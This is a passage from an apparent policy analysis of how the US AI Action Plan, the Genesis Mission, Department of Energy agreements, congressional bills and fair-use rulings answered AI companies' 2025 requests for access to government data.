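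Two more of the plan's measures concern federally funded researchers. The plan says agencies should consider the impact of datasets an applicant produced with earlier funding when they judge a grant proposal. They should also require researchers to "disclose" any non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in the research. The plan names no agency for either measure, and "disclose" could mean publishing a dataset or just identifying it.

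The plan also calls for technology companies to make more of their computing power, models and data available to researchers through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would help set up "regulatory sandboxes," where companies could test AI tools quickly if they committed to sharing data and results openly.

The plan most clearly benefits researchers. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*, described it as pushing science agencies to expand "researcher access" to data. Companies, like anyone else, could use any dataset that a researcher publishes. The plan leaves open whether companies would qualify for access to restricted data.

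### The plan and the March requests

| Request in March 2025 | Closest measure in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: government-held or government-supported data | Disclosure by funded researchers, controlled access to restricted data | Partly matched |
| OpenAI: paper records in digital form | None | Absent |
| OpenAI: models trained on classified data | Classified computing environments, standards for high-security data centers | Partly matched |
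| Google: government datasets for commercial training | Quality standards, disclosure by funded researchers | Partly matched |
| Google: datasets for scientists | NAIRR, scientific datasets | Matched |
| Google: machine-readable documents, privacy rules for anonymous data | None | Absent |
| Microsoft, according to PYMNTS: government and publicly funded data | Disclosure by funded researchers, controlled access | Partly matched |
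| IBM: shared computing and data resources | NAIRR | Matched |
| Hugging Face: public investment in open datasets, tax incentives, safeguards | Genome sequencing, credit for sharing data, secure environments | Partly matched |
| Anthropic: new survey questions on AI use | Studies using data that agencies already collect | Partly matched |

The plan only weakly matches what OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for on government data. It would improve scientific data and open some of it, but it doesn't include a general release of government datasets. It also leaves out fair use, which OpenAI had argued for at much greater length than access to federal data.

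Even a close match doesn't show that a company influenced the plan. The GenAI Collective had urged the White House to treat data as a "strategic asset," and the plan used very similar wording. But the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, had made much the same argument about biology. Its *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* called for sequencing on public lands and for standards to make biological data ready for AI, and both ideas are in the plan. Hujber, writing for the innovation group SSTI, thought the plan drew partly on the commission's report.

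Federal officials were also already working on the problem, so the White House could have written most of these measures without the companies' submissions. In May 2025, *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) extended the government's guidance on data quality to cover AI. In June, Kratsios told agencies to use public data repositories and standard formats for describing data, according to CDO Magazine's *OSTP Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on Implementing ‘Gold Standard Science’* (2025). The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government data, welcomed the plan too, and said that fuller "open by default" practices would support AI-ready datasets.

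### How the companies responded

The companies hardly mentioned data in their reactions. Scale AI said many of the plan's pillars closely reflected its own recommendations, and praised the measures on technology exports, government use of AI, data centers and workforce skills. It did not mention the section on scientific datasets, although Wang had warned Congress about data in April.

Anthropic welcomed the continuation of NAIRR, faster permits for data centers and support for safety testing. It criticized chip exports to China and the lack of transparency requirements for AI developers. It did not comment on opening federal data, which it had not requested.

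OpenAI mentioned data briefly in an October letter to OSTP. Lehane (2025) was pleased that the plan treated "chips, data, talent and energy" as important, then asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. His four groups of recommendations covered manufacturing, energy rules, workers, and national security together with federal use of AI. Federal data was probably still a low priority for OpenAI.

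### More detailed requests

OpenAI raised data access again on December 18, in a submission to OSTP about using AI to speed up science. Park (2025) made it one of four main themes in *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*. He wanted every agency to keep identifying "high-value datasets (scientific, environmental, health, etc.)" and to release them in machine-readable form for AI research and development. He also proposed that agencies update their data portals, and suggested that the government might create a central "AI Training Data Catalog" of the data it holds.

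This is more specific than OpenAI's March request, which named no fields and proposed no safeguards for unclassified data. Park said agencies must protect privacy and security, for example by removing identities from sensitive records, but that otherwise "the default should be open access for bona fide research use." He also suggested a biomedical data commons, where companies would contribute anonymized data in exchange for insights from the whole collection.

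It's unclear whether training a commercial model would count as "bona fide research use." Park's reference to AI research and development suggests that he meant to include developers as well as university scientists, but an agency could read the quoted phrase more narrowly. He also didn't list the datasets OpenAI wanted. He mentions NASA's satellite data only as an example of what a small university team could analyze with better computing resources.

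The reasons for the request had also changed. Park presented open data as a way to speed up discovery rather than as a fallback for copyrighted material. He brought up China when discussing electricity.

Scale AI's submission on the same subject focused more on the terms for sharing data. Scale AI wanted agencies to budget for data preparation directly instead of treating it as an indirect cost. It also wanted clearer rules for research that mixes public and private data. Under its proposal, companies could contribute their own datasets and tools and still sell what they developed, while the government would keep enough rights to evaluate and audit the results. The company said it had concentrated on the questions "most relevant to our business model."

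Google, by contrast, did not repeat its request for government training data in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026. It offered to help overhaul the country's "fragmented labor data infrastructure," but the purpose was to match job seekers with employers. The paper is mostly about regulating AI, so the omission is only weak evidence that Google had lost interest.

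OpenAI and Scale AI had therefore become more specific about how the government should share data, but they still hadn't said which files it should release first.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, more than three weeks before OpenAI's December submission. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes federal scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world. DOE was to build a platform that uses these datasets to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

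The order came closer than the Action Plan to what OpenAI had asked for in March. DOE had 120 days, until March 24, 2026, to identify an initial set of data and models, "including digitization, standardization, metadata, and provenance tracking." It also had to plan how to bring in data from other agencies, federally funded research, universities and approved companies. OpenAI's first request included "government-supported" data, meaning federally funded research, and its second was for digitization. But the order covers only data useful to the mission, so it wouldn't lead anyone to scan an agency's old correspondence.

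In December 2025, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations, including large AI developers. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists xAI among them. According to American Infrastructure, the agreements were memorandums of understanding, and the other partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding normally records the parties' intentions, so signing one would not by itself entitle a company to any data.

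In October 2026, 11 partners also committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google contributed too. The companies may see this partly as a way to get scientists used to their products.

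By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and 20 federal agencies were taking part, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Wilkinson found that more companies took part in the first 278 team awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits did.

Some companies can now access government data through the American Science Cloud, a shared platform for models, datasets and computing power. DOE gave four national laboratories $40 million to build it, and FYI, a science policy news service, reported that the platform would distribute models and data to the wider research community. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reported that 342 organizations, including private companies, had access after the first funding round. These organizations may not have access to every dataset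 on the platform.

### Terms for companies

Trump's order provided for controlled access to data rather than open data. It required DOE to write standard data-use and model-sharing agreements, vet outside users, and apply "uniform and stringent" access rules.

The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted in July, sets out the conditions for teams that win Genesis funding. Foreign entities can't take part without a waiver, and no participant may be owned or controlled by a foreign country of concern. Teams must do the work in the United States unless DOE agrees otherwise. DOE reviews each team for foreign influence after selection and during the project, and can restrict its access to data if it finds a risk. Companies can't appeal the results.

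The most important commercial question is whether a company can use what it learns from a national laboratory's data in its own products. The main agreement doesn't settle this for every project. It refers to a separate appendix on data rights, which has "open" and "proprietary" versions. Each team also negotiates its own project agreement, which may include a data-use agreement. Two companies working with similar data could therefore get different rights.

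Participants must also give an assurance that, to the best of their knowledge and after reasonable checks, the data and AI products they use or deliver do not infringe anyone's intellectual property, including copyright. A developer facing lawsuits over its training data might hesitate to promise that about its main model.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has also been asking companies for data. In 2026 it started Genesis Open Models, a program to produce scientific models that anyone can download and adapt, with the American developer Arcee AI as its first partner. DOE invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute scientific text, code and datasets, and let them propose the terms of use. Foreign laboratories that DOE would not allow into a funded project could also download the finished models.

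### Unfinished work and new bills

Much of the data work was still unfinished in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Data Team Fact Sheet* said the mission's data team "is standing up" a system for governing data across the mission. NASA, which holds some of the government's best-known scientific data, was still "exploring" how its data could help. According to the Data Foundation (2026), OSTP acknowledged in an August report that much of the nation's most valuable scientific data was inaccessible or uncurated, a problem the Action Plan had set out to fix more than a year earlier.

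The mission also depends on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. The mission's director, Darío Gil, wanted Congress to put it into law and spend more on research, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

In Congress, the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Data Act* (2026), a bill from March, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for preparing open government data for AI training. NIST would also identify other federal data that agencies should make available to AI developers, or recommend ways to find it. The bill also covers intellectual property problems that arise from combining federal and proprietary data. These provisions are close to what OpenAI and Scale AI had asked OSTP for, although the bill would let agencies decide what to release.

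A similar House bill would require guidelines from NIST. FYI's *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026) records its introduction on June 18 and no later action. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026) describes a narrower proposal that would require some federally funded researchers to produce AI-ready biological data. That requirement would go further than the Action Plan, which only asked the NSTC to recommend standards.

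### Fair use in the courts

The tighter copyright rules OpenAI had feared had mostly not arrived by December 2026, at least for developers of generative AI. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two federal judges in California found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one of them warned that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic, which won one of the cases, settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

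On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a rival search tool on case summaries from the legal database Westlaw. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains undecided.

The ROSS case also shows how far public records can replace copyrighted material. ROSS could copy federal judges' opinions for free, but Westlaw's editors had written the summaries. Opening more court records would have given ROSS more opinions to train on, but it still would have needed to write its own summaries or pay for someone else's.

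Google continued to rely on fair use. In its June 2026 paper, it compared training on public web pages to an art student walking through a gallery, and said it already pays for some specialized content that isn't public. OpenAI's position is less settled. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). If OpenAI loses, it will have a much stronger reason to ask for government data again.
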